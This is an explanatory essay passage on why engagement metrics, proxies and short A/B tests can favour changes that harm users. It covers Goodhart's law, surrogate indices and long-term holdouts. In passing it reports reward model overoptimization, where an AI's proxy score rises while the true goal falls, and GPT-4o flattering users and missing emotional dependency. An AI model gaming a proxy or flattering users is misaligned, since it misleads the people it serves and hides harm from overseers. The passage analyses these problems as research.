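Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and variance is the SD squared. The covariance of interest and signal is 1, because interest contributes its own variance and appeal contributes nothing. The variance of the signal is 1 + 4 = 5. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 1/5, so items that score 5 points above the mean on the signal are on average 1 point above the mean in interest and 4 points above it in appeal. Picking one still helps the user, but the gain in interest is only a fifth of the gain in the signal.

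Now suppose that appealing items tend to be worse for people, with a correlation of −0.6 between interest and appeal. Videos that explain a subject properly may start slowly, for example, or the most flattering answers may leave out bad news. The covariance of interest and appeal is then −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, so the covariance of interest and signal is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The variance of the signal is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. An item 5 points above average on the signal is now about 0.4 points below average in interest, so users would be better off if the company chose items at random instead of by the signal.

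In this example, choosing by signal does harm once the correlation falls below −0.5, the negative of the ratio of the two SDs. If surface appeal varied less than interest, no correlation could make choosing by signal harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the general case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that when the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and metric, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the metric is almost useless for telling better from worse among the very top scorers.

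A company could therefore look for a signal that depends less on surface appeal. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings are such a signal, since people reflect more when they rate a film than when they pick one. If ratings cut the SD of appeal from 2 to 0.5 and the correlation stayed at −0.6, the covariance of interest and signal would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and choosing by ratings would help the user. The assumption is plausible for films but much less safe for an assistant's answers, because a person who has just read praise in an answer may rate it by how it felt.

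Users can be worse off even without temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a population in which most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content. In this model, a system that ranks items by predicted engagement can deliver much less value than it could. Because a feed shows several items at once, the system can remedy this with very little loss of engagement by including a few risky items that some people might love alongside the popular ones.

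### Goodhart's law

Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people start using them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examined when this is true in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

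El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the effect of selecting strictly on a measure depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. If the gap follows a bell curve and is independent of the goal, the measure becomes less useful only very slowly as selection gets stricter. Some quantities, such as the popularity of online videos, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If the gap has heavier tails than the goal, the very highest scores are mostly due to the gap, and beyond some point stricter selection can make things worse. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule that even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most analysts would consider excellent, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than the top 49% of options. A feed that shows a user a few dozen posts out of 1,700 candidates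 is far more selective than that.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind the law. The examples above show two of them. Picking basketball players by height alone is a "regressional" failure, because height is an imperfect guide to skill. The independent version of the selection model works the same way. In an "extremal" failure, optimisation pushes beyond the range where the measure tracked the goal, as when the company keeps raising p past the point where Tom's welfare peaks. The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial.

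Independent bell-shaped noise in a proxy can make progress toward the true goal slower than it looks, but it cannot reverse that progress. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which an AI system's score on a proxy kept rising while a "gold" score, which stood for the true goal, rose and then fell. Either the noise in those experiments had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved.

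*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closest, of the work covered here, to turning the adage into a theorem. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, which all draw on one limited resource, and a machine optimizes an objective that omits some of them. The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and because attention is limited, the squares of the scores can total at most 100. The company measures only ad revenue and engagement quality.

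Suppose the feed starts with scores of 1 on both measured attributes and 7 on both unmeasured ones, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts attention towards the measured attributes, the total rises, peaking at 20 when all four scores reach 5. The system continues past this point because the measured scores can still rise. If no score can fall below zero, it stops with about 7.1 on each measured attribute and zero on the others. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, while the company's metric has risen steadily from 2 to 14.1.

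Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any objective that omits something the user values eventually leaves the user worse off, even as the signal rises, provided that two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains. The first condition fits a feed quite well, because an evening has only so many hours and viewing competes with sleep. However, the theorem describes where optimisation ends up, and a product in its early stages may have plenty of room to improve what it measures without making anything else worse.

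They also give two remedies. The machine can hold the omitted attributes fixed while it improves the others, or people can regularly revise its objective to include whichever attributes they would now gain most from improving slightly. In the model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. But the model assumes that the people revising the objective can see every attribute, including the omitted ones, and a company that keeps no record of how its users sleep cannot tell when sleep has become what matters most.

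### Whether Tom's reflective self is the true one

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly judge welfare by the reflective self's preferences, and a different choice changes the answer. Suppose Tom gets some pleasure from the videos he watches after losing interest, and an analyst counts it at 0.5 per video. With p at 0.9, his welfare is 5.5 instead of 1. If the analyst counts it at 1.2, his welfare is 11.8, which is higher than the 10 he would have had with no impulsive self.

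Economists have a standard formula for the conflict between the two selves, and the same choice arises there. It values a plan at

value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what the person experiences now, u₁ what they experience one period later, and so on. The factor δ reduces later experiences gradually. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces everything that isn't happening now by the same proportion, and economists call this present bias. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, and suppose another hour of videos gives Tom 3 units of pleasure tonight and costs him 4 units of tiredness tomorrow. Tonight he values the hour at 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so he watches. In the morning, when both the pleasure and the tiredness lay ahead, he valued it at 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5 and planned to go to bed.

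When economists use this formula to judge welfare, they commonly set β to 1, which means judging Tom's welfare by his morning preferences. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" already implies that the evening choice is a mistake. They list the right standard of welfare as an open question. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe the more radical doubt that people may construct judgements only when asked for them. If so, Tom's reflective self is as doubtful as the inner agent that Infante and colleagues reject.

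The objection is weaker against the model than against some uses of it. If Tom regularly sets himself a limit, overruns it and is sorry, the reflective self fairly summarises something he does. Applying the same equations to Dan, who has no regrets, would mean assigning him a value of v that he doesn't recognise.

Setting W, what a person gives up by staying, also requires a judgement about their alternatives. Anwar and colleagues contrast someone who would otherwise be scrolling through something worse with a student who ought to be revising for an exam. With v at 2 and both p and q at 0.9, a session is worth 10.5 if W is 0.5 and −8.5 if W is 1.5. The same feed can therefore be good for one viewer and bad for another, or good for the same viewer on Saturday and bad on Sunday night.

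### Whether videos are alike and independent

The model assumes that every video is drawn independently from the same pool. Real feeds put the most promising items first, so both value and moreishness may fall as a session goes on. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a session uses too little of the available content to change the pool much. They also solve a version in which Tom's interest fades steadily instead of ending at a random moment. He then plans in advance when to stop but keeps watching past that point whenever a video hooks him, so the main pattern still holds.

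Habit is a more serious omission. If tonight's viewing makes Tom more susceptible tomorrow, p is no longer a fixed property of the content, and a week-long test will understate the effect over a year. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions change what the user likes, and there too, pushing the metric far enough worsened results on the actual goal. Habits can also benefit a person, and a model without learning leaves out those gains too. Someone who learns to enjoy demanding documentaries gets more value from each later one.

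### Whether users foresee their own behaviour

Tom quits when his welfare falls below zero because he estimates it correctly. The company can therefore take away everything he gains but cannot leave him worse off than if he had never opened the app. Suppose instead that p is 0.95 and Tom believes it is 0.5. He expects a session of 11 videos and a welfare of 9, but he gets 29 videos and a welfare of −9. If he goes on believing that the session was an exception, he comes back the next day, and the company sees very long sessions from a loyal user.

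Ericson and Laibson treat people's tendency to underestimate their own procrastination as well documented, and they ask why experience doesn't correct it. Later experiments with phones and social media have estimated how large these self-control problems are. To the extent that users are naive in this way, the zero in Kleinberg and colleagues' model overstates how well off they are.

Tom takes whatever the app offers, but many people deliberately skip things to see fewer of them, and Shirali models users who do this. Suppose a tempting video holds a person for 10 minutes and a more rewarding one for only 4. If she always accepts the rewarding kind, she has to turn down the tempting kind more than 60% of the time before an algorithm that maximises viewing time will switch to the rewarding kind. Each time she refuses, she gives up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali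 finds that only users who look far enough ahead will do this, and the algorithm steers the rest towards whatever best serves its objective. How far ahead they must look depends partly on other users, whose habits shape what the algorithm shows by default. Adding a button that does nothing except let people signal their lack of interest, with one extra click, makes it considerably easier for them to steer the algorithm.

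*Addictive Platforms* identifies conditions under which competition makes users worse off, even though a rival could try to attract them with a less addictive product. When attention is scarce, each platform gains by taking attention from the others, and it can do so by making its service more addictive, even if the service gets worse. Restricting how much people use the platforms can then make users better off.

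### Possibility and frequency

Each of these models shows that, given its assumptions, a signal can rise while users become worse off, and several don't assume a greedy company or a foolish user. None of them measures how often this happens. Tom's values of p and q and the correlation of −0.6 are illustrative, and some other values would give better outcomes for users. If p were 0.1, the average viewer would overstay by a ninth of a video, and session length would be a very good guide to welfare unless the company padded its content. Estimating p for a real product, or the correlation between appeal and interest, requires a measure of how users fare that doesn't come from the signal itself.

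## Why A/B tests favour short-term measures

A/B tests could in principle measure users' long-term interests if companies recorded outcomes such as savings or sleep a year later. But tests that inform a launch usually last a week or two, and companies usually judge them by signals that appear quickly. Some of the reasons are statistical and would apply even to a company with the best intentions.

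### How many users a test needs

Two groups always differ a little by chance, so a test needs enough users for a real effect to stand out. Analysts often use this rule:

users per group = 16 × variance / effect²

For a yes-or-no outcome that a share p of users have, the variance is p(1 − p). The rule gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

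| Outcome | Change to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share, among people who vote | 50% to 51% | 40,000 |
| Users still active after 90 days | 80% to 80.1% | 2.56 million |
| Rare harm, every case recorded | 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 |
| Rare harm, one case in twenty recorded | 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 4.8 million |

A change in retention is as easy to detect as an equally large change in approval. Detecting a change of one percentage point in 90-day retention would take only 25,600 users per group. But a single change to a product seldom has that large an effect on whether people stay, which also depends on prices, rivals and what else is happening in their lives. A change of a tenth of a point still matters, since it represents 100,000 people for a product with 100 million users.

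The café owner's loss is the rare kind of harm. Suppose flattery doubles the rate of such losses and the company hears of only one in twenty. The rates in its records are then 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000, and it needs twenty times as many users to tell them apart as it would if it heard of every loss. OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update showed that people liked the new version, but a test like that could easily miss a harm this rare.

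Suppose a company checks retention anyway, with 40,000 users per group, and the new version really lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. The test has about a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant fall and a 1% chance of showing a significant rise. Even a significant fall would be weak evidence, as *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) explains. If 100 out of 300 changes lower retention by a tenth of a point and the other 200 have no effect, tests of this size would show a significant fall for about five of the harmful changes and five of the harmless ones. A manager who dismissed such a result as noise would be right about half the time. With 2.56 million users per group, the tests would flag about 80 harmful changes and still only five harmless ones.

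Running the test for longer would seem to help, because more users enter it every day. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, found that at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, it did not help with visits per user. The uncertainty in a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(SD / mean) / √(number of users)

As a test runs longer, it includes more users, but the gap between daily visitors and people who came once also grows, so the standard deviation of visits per user rises faster than the mean. These two effects nearly cancelled out, and the uncertainty changed by less than 10% over 31 days. Bing could get a more precise answer only by putting more users into the test each day. Kohavi and colleagues still considered visits per user the key metric to raise, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

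### Effects that outlast the test

People take time to adjust to a product. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google measured "ads blindness", people's tendency to stop clicking on ads after seeing poor ones. They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in search results. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.

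An invented example shows how a short test goes wrong. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 6% at once, and users eventually become 9% less willing to click. If the adjustment follows

share of the adjustment completed after t days = 1 − e^(−t/45)

then it is only 27% complete after two weeks, and revenue is still about 3.4% up. The gain disappears at around day 45. In the long run the company earns 3.5% less than before it added the ads, although a two-week test would have told it to go ahead.

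Google could not solve this just by running tests for months. The immediate effect of showing more ads changes with the season and with other updates to the system, and those changes can be much larger than the gradual change in users' habits. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore gave both groups the same version after the test, so any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what the groups had seen before. To get results sooner, they also showed the new version to a second set of users, chosen afresh each day from people who otherwise saw the old one. Each day, these users saw the same thing as the group that had the new version throughout, and the two differed only in what they had seen before.

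Hohnhold and colleagues report in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015) that people's willingness to click ads depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, and of the pages those ads led to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search results by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users' experience and the business.

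Novelty can mislead in a similar way. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a new tab, recorded clicks on the link rose. Some of the increase probably came from people who were surprised by the new tab and clicked again, an effect that soon wears off. Some of it was a measurement error, because some browsers lost fewer click records when the original page stayed open. The lasting effect was smaller but still positive, and Microsoft kept the change.

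Kohavi and colleagues think people blame novelty too often. They could not find one experiment at Microsoft in which novelty or unfamiliarity had reversed a significant result and made it significant in the opposite direction. Most apparent trends in the first few days were due to chance. In one test, a metric climbed steadily for four days even though both groups had received the same version. If this is typical, a short test will often get the size of an effect wrong but seldom its direction.

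Pinterest, where people save pictures to themed collections, has reported a change of direction. He, He and colleagues described it in a 2026 post on the company's engineering blog, *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed*. Since 2021 Pinterest had used software that kept the feed from filling up with near-identical pictures. For a pair of pictures, the basic calculation is

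score = relevance of the first × relevance of the second − similarity²

Two pictures that each have a relevance of 1, and a similarity of 0.9 to each other, score only 0.19 as a pair. Replacing one with a picture that has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the score to 0.76, so the software trades some immediate appeal for variety.

When Pinterest removed this software for some users, they saved more pictures on the first day, but by the second week the effect was negative. Time spent was down by more than 2% after the first week. He and colleagues point out that a narrow feed also reinforces itself, because people can only click on what they see and the system learns from those clicks. This effect is different from novelty, so the result does not contradict Microsoft's experience. The post gives no sample size or margin of error, so the first-day rise may have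 been partly noise.

### Users who leave

Suppose half of an app's 1,000 users spend 60 minutes a day on it and half spend 10, for an average of 35. A redesign annoys the light users, and 100 of them leave. The average among the remaining users rises 8% to 37.8 minutes, although nobody spends more time on the app. An analyst can avoid this mistake by counting everyone assigned to the redesign, with zero minutes for those who left, which lowers the average to 34. But only people who still use the app can give thumbs-up ratings or answer surveys, and the test never includes people who left because of an earlier change.

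Bing ran into a related problem when a bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues break down the monthly number of searches as follows:

searches = users × visits per user × searches per visit

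In an invented example, 1,000 people each visit Bing 10 times a month and make 2 searches per visit, for a total of 20,000 searches. If poor results force them to make 2.2 searches per visit, the total rises to 22,000. If 100 people then give up on Bing and the rest visit 9 times instead of 10, it falls to 17,820. A short test would detect the rise in searches per visit but could miss the drop in visits. It could not show the loss of users, because the company decides how many people to put in each group.

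Kohavi and colleagues argue that customers would have moved to competitors over time. They did not measure this, and a search company would be unlikely to leave such a bug in place long enough to do so. They do have evidence that a bad experience can have lasting effects. Three months after a different bug, the groups of users it had affected had still not fully returned to their earlier levels. Bing discovered such after-effects when it reused the same groups across experiments and the later ones gave strange results. If it had reshuffled its users each time, the damage would have been spread evenly across the new groups and would have been much harder to see.

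Notifications can drive people away too. The online guide *Push Notifications* warns that unwelcome ones lead people to turn them off or delete the app, so the company permanently loses a way of reaching them. Suppose an extra notification brings 50 more visits from 1,000 people but makes two of them turn notifications off. If future notifications would have prompted each of those two to visit 40 more times, the company loses 80 visits to gain 50, but a short test records mostly the gain.

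Clicks can also exaggerate what a notification achieves. Meta (2022) describes a model that picked which daily digests Instagram should send by predicting who would click on them. The click rate went up significantly, but many of the digests went to very active users, who would have seen the same stories without prompting.

### Effects that spread and add up

An ordinary A/B test assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, which is a poor assumption for a social network. Suppose a change makes people's posts angrier. Posting this way lowers a person's well-being by 1 unit, and their friends' angrier posts lower it by up to 2 more, in proportion to the share of their friends who have the new version. If half of all users get it at random, about half of each person's friends have it. Users of the new version then lose about 2 units and users of the old one lose about 1,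 so the test measures a loss of about 1, even though each person would lose 3 if everyone had the new version.

A company can avoid this problem by assigning whole communities or periods of time to each version, but it then has far fewer units to compare. Gwern randomised pairs of days to study banner ads on a personal website, and measured the site's total traffic over 288 days in 2017. This approach can detect the loss of readers who stayed away because somebody else didn't share a link, as well as those put off directly by the ads. After correcting a flaw in the randomisation, Gwern estimated that the ads reduced traffic by 9.7%, much more than the loss of about 3% at which they would still have been worth running. Most companies would find it hard to devote nine months to one question about ads.

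Small harms can also accumulate over many launches. According to Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, larger companies start more than 100 experimental treatments every working day. Suppose that in one year a company launches 30 changes that each lower 90-day retention by a tenth of a point. Detecting any one of these effects would require 2.56 million users per group, so typical tests would probably miss all 30. Together they would take retention from 80% to 77%, and a comparison with users who had received none of the changes would need only about 3,000 people per group. Collis says in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep a holdout group for this purpose. A holdout can reveal that the year's launches did harm overall, but not which ones were responsible.

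The small effects of launches on retention will largely cancel out if each launch is as likely to raise retention as to lower it. Harm accumulates when the changes that do well on quick signals tend to be worse for users, because a company that selects launches by clicks will then tend to select the harmful ones. In the earlier model, for example, appealing items tended to serve users badly.

### What teams are rewarded for

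At the time of the bug, two of the Bing executives' main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them. Kohavi and colleagues observed that if the short-term versions of these measures had been reliable, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose. They recommended judging experiments mainly by visits per user instead, and reducing the number of searches people needed as long as they still found what they were looking for.

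Quarterly targets give teams another reason to prefer quick measures, even if nobody wants to harm users. In thirteen weeks a team can run six two-week tests one after another, but at most one that lasts 90 days. A team that waits for the longer test may have no results to show when managers review its work, and another team may get credit for any later change in retention.

People who have built a feature also tend to interpret results in its favour. Kohavi and colleagues describe teams that see a poor result in the first few days, notice what looks like an upward trend, and conclude that users are getting used to the change. The researchers admit that early trends had fooled them several times too.

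### How companies found the problem

These cases also support A/B testing, since Google and Pinterest discovered the problems by experiment. Hohnhold and colleagues used their long studies to build a model that predicts long-term effects from quick measures of ad quality, so that each later decision wouldn't need a study lasting months. Short-term and long-term results can also agree. Kohavi's later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which shares its title with the Bing paper, describes a new layout for ad titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. Bing repeated the test several times over a long period and found no significant harm to its main measures of user experience. Some of those measures can be insensitive, so the result is stronger evidence against a large harm than against a small one.

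Finding the problems took more than an ordinary test, however. Each of Google's studies usually lasted about three months and produced a single data point for the model, and Hohnhold and colleagues remark on how odd it was to have so little data at Google. Pinterest had to remove a part of its system that it already believed in. At Bing, the people running the experiment could see that the search results were bad, so they knew not to trust the metrics. The equivalent check for an AI assistant that flatters its users would be to have someone read its answers and judge whether the advice was good.

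In an even longer experiment, Facebook kept a random set of users free of ads in their news feeds for nine years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used a deactivation experiment to compare how much users with and without ads valued Facebook. They found no significant difference among 53,083 users. So although Google's users learned to ignore poor ads, and Gwern's ads apparently drove readers away, ads don't necessarily make every product noticeably less valuable to its users.

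Four of the seven people who wrote that paper worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. Staff at Google, Microsoft and Pinterest also wrote the accounts of their own products, and Gwern's test is the only one here that didn't involve a large company. Companies also choose which results to publish, and they have much more reason to announce that they did better after cutting ads than to publish a test in which something bad for users kept making money.

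The later outcomes in the Google, Bing and Pinterest cases were also forms of use, such as clicks on ads, visits and time spent. They can show that users are losing patience with a product, but they would not show any problem in Dan's case, because he kept coming back to his videos even though he lost touch with his friends.

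## Attempts to measure long-term value

A company that wants to know how a change will affect its users in six months can forecast from early data, keep some users on the old version and wait, or look for a better early signal than clicks. Companies have tried all three, mostly to predict their own results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. It describes the standard problem as using seven days of test data to predict how many people will use a product daily in six months. Even an accurate prediction of that number would not show whether people benefit from using the product.

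### The surrogate index

Doctors often cannot wait to see whether a cancer drug prolongs life, so they check whether it shrinks tumours, using tumour size as a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one forecast of the long-term outcome. The method requires data from an experiment that has run just long enough to record the surrogates, and a second dataset that records both the surrogates and the long-term outcome for each person.

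Suppose a company is testing a warmer version of its assistant and wants to know how many more users will still be using it in six months. In its records of past users, each extra visit in the first two weeks goes with a 2-point higher chance of staying, and each extra finished task with a 3-point higher chance. In the test, the warmer version adds half a visit per user but takes away a tenth of a finished task. With a linear model, the forecast is

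predicted effect = (2 × 0.5) + (3 × −0.1) = 0.7 percentage points

so the company would launch it.

The forecast is right only if three assumptions hold. First, assignment to the two versions must be fair, which randomisation ensures. Second, past users and test users with the same early measures must have the same later outcomes on average. Third, the change must affect the later outcome only through the early measures. Statisticians call this third assumption surrogacy, and it is usually the hardest to defend.

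Suppose the warmer version also makes people less careful about checking its advice. This has no visible effect on visits or finished tasks within two weeks, but over six months bad advice drives away 1.5% of users. The true effect is then 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 points. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that normally goes with good outcomes but worsens the outcome itself.

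The paradox can also arise when the early measures capture everything the change does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time visit more in the first two weeks and are also more likely to stay. If an extra visit raises the chance of staying by only 0.5 points, and free time accounts for the rest of the correlation, the warmer version's effect is (0.5 × 0.5) − 0.3 = −0.05 points.

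Athey and colleagues tested their method, the surrogate index, on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers had followed participants for nine years, over which the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, using the first six quarters of Riverside data and nine-year records from three other Californian sites. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given 11.7 points, which was too high because the benefit faded. But with data from only one quarter, the index gave 1.1 points, and nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the nine-year results. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

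Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine long-running trials in development economics. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average, which they attribute partly to missing surrogates. They found no sign that the error was smaller where the model predicted outcomes more accurately in the historical data, so a company can't assume that a model that fits past data well will forecast well. An error of 0.05 SD matters little when a programme has a large effect, but Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a feed's ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than that, so a forecast of such an outcome could be mostly error.

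### Drugs that improved the surrogate

A well-known failure of a surrogate measure comes from heart medicine. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate measure before the comparison began. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

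Irregular heartbeats were a fair warning sign in untreated patients, but became a poor guide once doctors suppressed them with drugs that had their own dangers. Something similar can happen with return visits. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a team notices that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer indicates what it did when people came back unprompted.

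*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticises doctors for applying the heart trial's result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Most participants at the workshop had a similar concern about platforms. They thought that a surrogate works only for the kind of change a company has tested it on, so that an index built from notification experiments could be very misleading about changes to ranking.

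### How well the forecasts match later results

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked forecasts against results for 1,098 new versions in 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation software. They predicted the 63-day average of a metric from its values over the first 14 days. The forecast and the measured average led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

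That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. About 79% of the versions had no significant effect after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about all of those. Launch decisions are a more informative test. The forecast identified 65% of the versions that were worth launching. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the forecast, 79% were worth launching and none turned out to be significantly worse.

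Zhang and colleagues consider this good enough. They estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests than two-month tests to find as many improvements, but could run up to four times as many in the same period. This gives the company a strong reason to use the shorter tests. However, the forecast was fairly easy to make, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average it predicts. Two months may also be too short for a slow harm to appear.

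*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period. Once the researchers had more than a month of data, forecasts from a surrogate index became indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. Revenue is an even worse measure of users' interests than return visits, since someone who keeps forgetting to cancel a subscription brings in as much as someone who is glad to have it.

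Companies with a large stock of past tests can also use them to decide which early metric to trust. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, rate a metric by

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise ratio)

Alignment is the correlation between changes' true effects on the metric and their true effects on the long-term outcome. The noise ratio is the random error in a test relative to how much changes usually move the metric, and it falls as the test gets bigger.

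Suppose survey answers have an alignment of 0.8 but a noise ratio of 8 in a test with a million users, while clicks have an alignment of 0.4 and a noise ratio of 0.44. The survey scores 0.8/3 = 0.27 and clicks score 0.4/1.2 = 0.33, so clicks are the better metric for the company to use. With ten million users, the noise ratios drop to 0.8 and 0.044, the scores become 0.60 and 0.39, and the survey is better. A company that can only run small tests therefore has a sound statistical reason to prefer the metric that is less closely aligned with its goal.

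Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 past tests of a large recommendation system. Their best combination of three metrics scored 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. Under their model, a metric that scores 0.30 matches the direction of the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 60% figure includes many changes that have almost no effect, for which the direction matters little. The result is still modest for a company with hundreds of past experiments to learn from, and it relies on new changes resembling the old ones.

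### Waiting for the result

The only way to check forecasts is to run some experiments for longer. Most participants at the workshop thought that effects often change in size between a short test and a long one but seldom change direction. At Pinterest, an experiment with badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effect of playing more or fewer ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

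Sigerson and colleagues also collect published cases in which the direction did change. Three of them involve the quality of what people saw:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, time spent is higher than without the change |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking, mainly those against clickbait and ad-filled sites | After a month, people see about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they are less active overall |
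| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time is higher than in the holdout |

In each case, a test of a few weeks would have favoured the version that people eventually used less. Bing has produced similar evidence by deliberately making its search results less relevant. People at first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This supports what Kohavi and colleagues had argued, but could not show, about the earlier bug.

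Reversals are more interesting to report than results that hold steady, so the published cases probably exaggerate how common reversals are. But the evidence that they are rare is not strong either. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies mostly reserve long experiments for major changes and stop the ones that start badly, so they have little data on the long-term effects of harmful changes.

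A long holdout requires engineers to keep the old version working for months, and if the new version is better, people in the holdout go without it. The two groups also get harder to keep separate. The software behind a feed learns from what users do, and if it learns from both groups, behaviour produced by the new version will affect what people see in the old one. If the company separates the data, the version being tested learns from different data than it would after launch.

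The company also keeps changing the product during the test. If it launches a redesign in January, revises it in March and June, and compares users with the holdout group in December, the difference reflects the redesign and both revisions together, and the January version no longer exists. A developer of an AI assistant might well have retired the model it was testing before a twelve-month result came in.

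Despite these drawbacks, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the aggregate results and submit them to independent audits. As of August 2026, platforms still fell well short of this. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven had run some experiments on single features for three months or longer, but platforms usually reserved dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes. They were even further from meeting the recommendation to publish results. For example, outsiders know about the early results of Facebook's clickbait holdout from an internal company document.

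### Return visits

A company that can't wait a year can still measure something more meaningful than clicks. Jonathan Stray, who worked on both workshop papers, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. OpenAI similarly writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

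Return visits are some evidence of long-term value, because choosing to open a product again is more deliberate than watching the next video, and people who have had enough can stop coming back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, tracking return visits would have revealed the problem with Tom's feed, but only once he quit.

But people also return out of habit, as Dan does, or because they depend on a product. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency, and a dependent user is likely to return daily. People may also stay away because the product helped them. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to help them understand lab results. If the answer is good and the results are fine, that person may have no reason to come back for months. A student who learns from the assistant how to write an essay without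 it will also use it less. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but doesn't explain how in the post.

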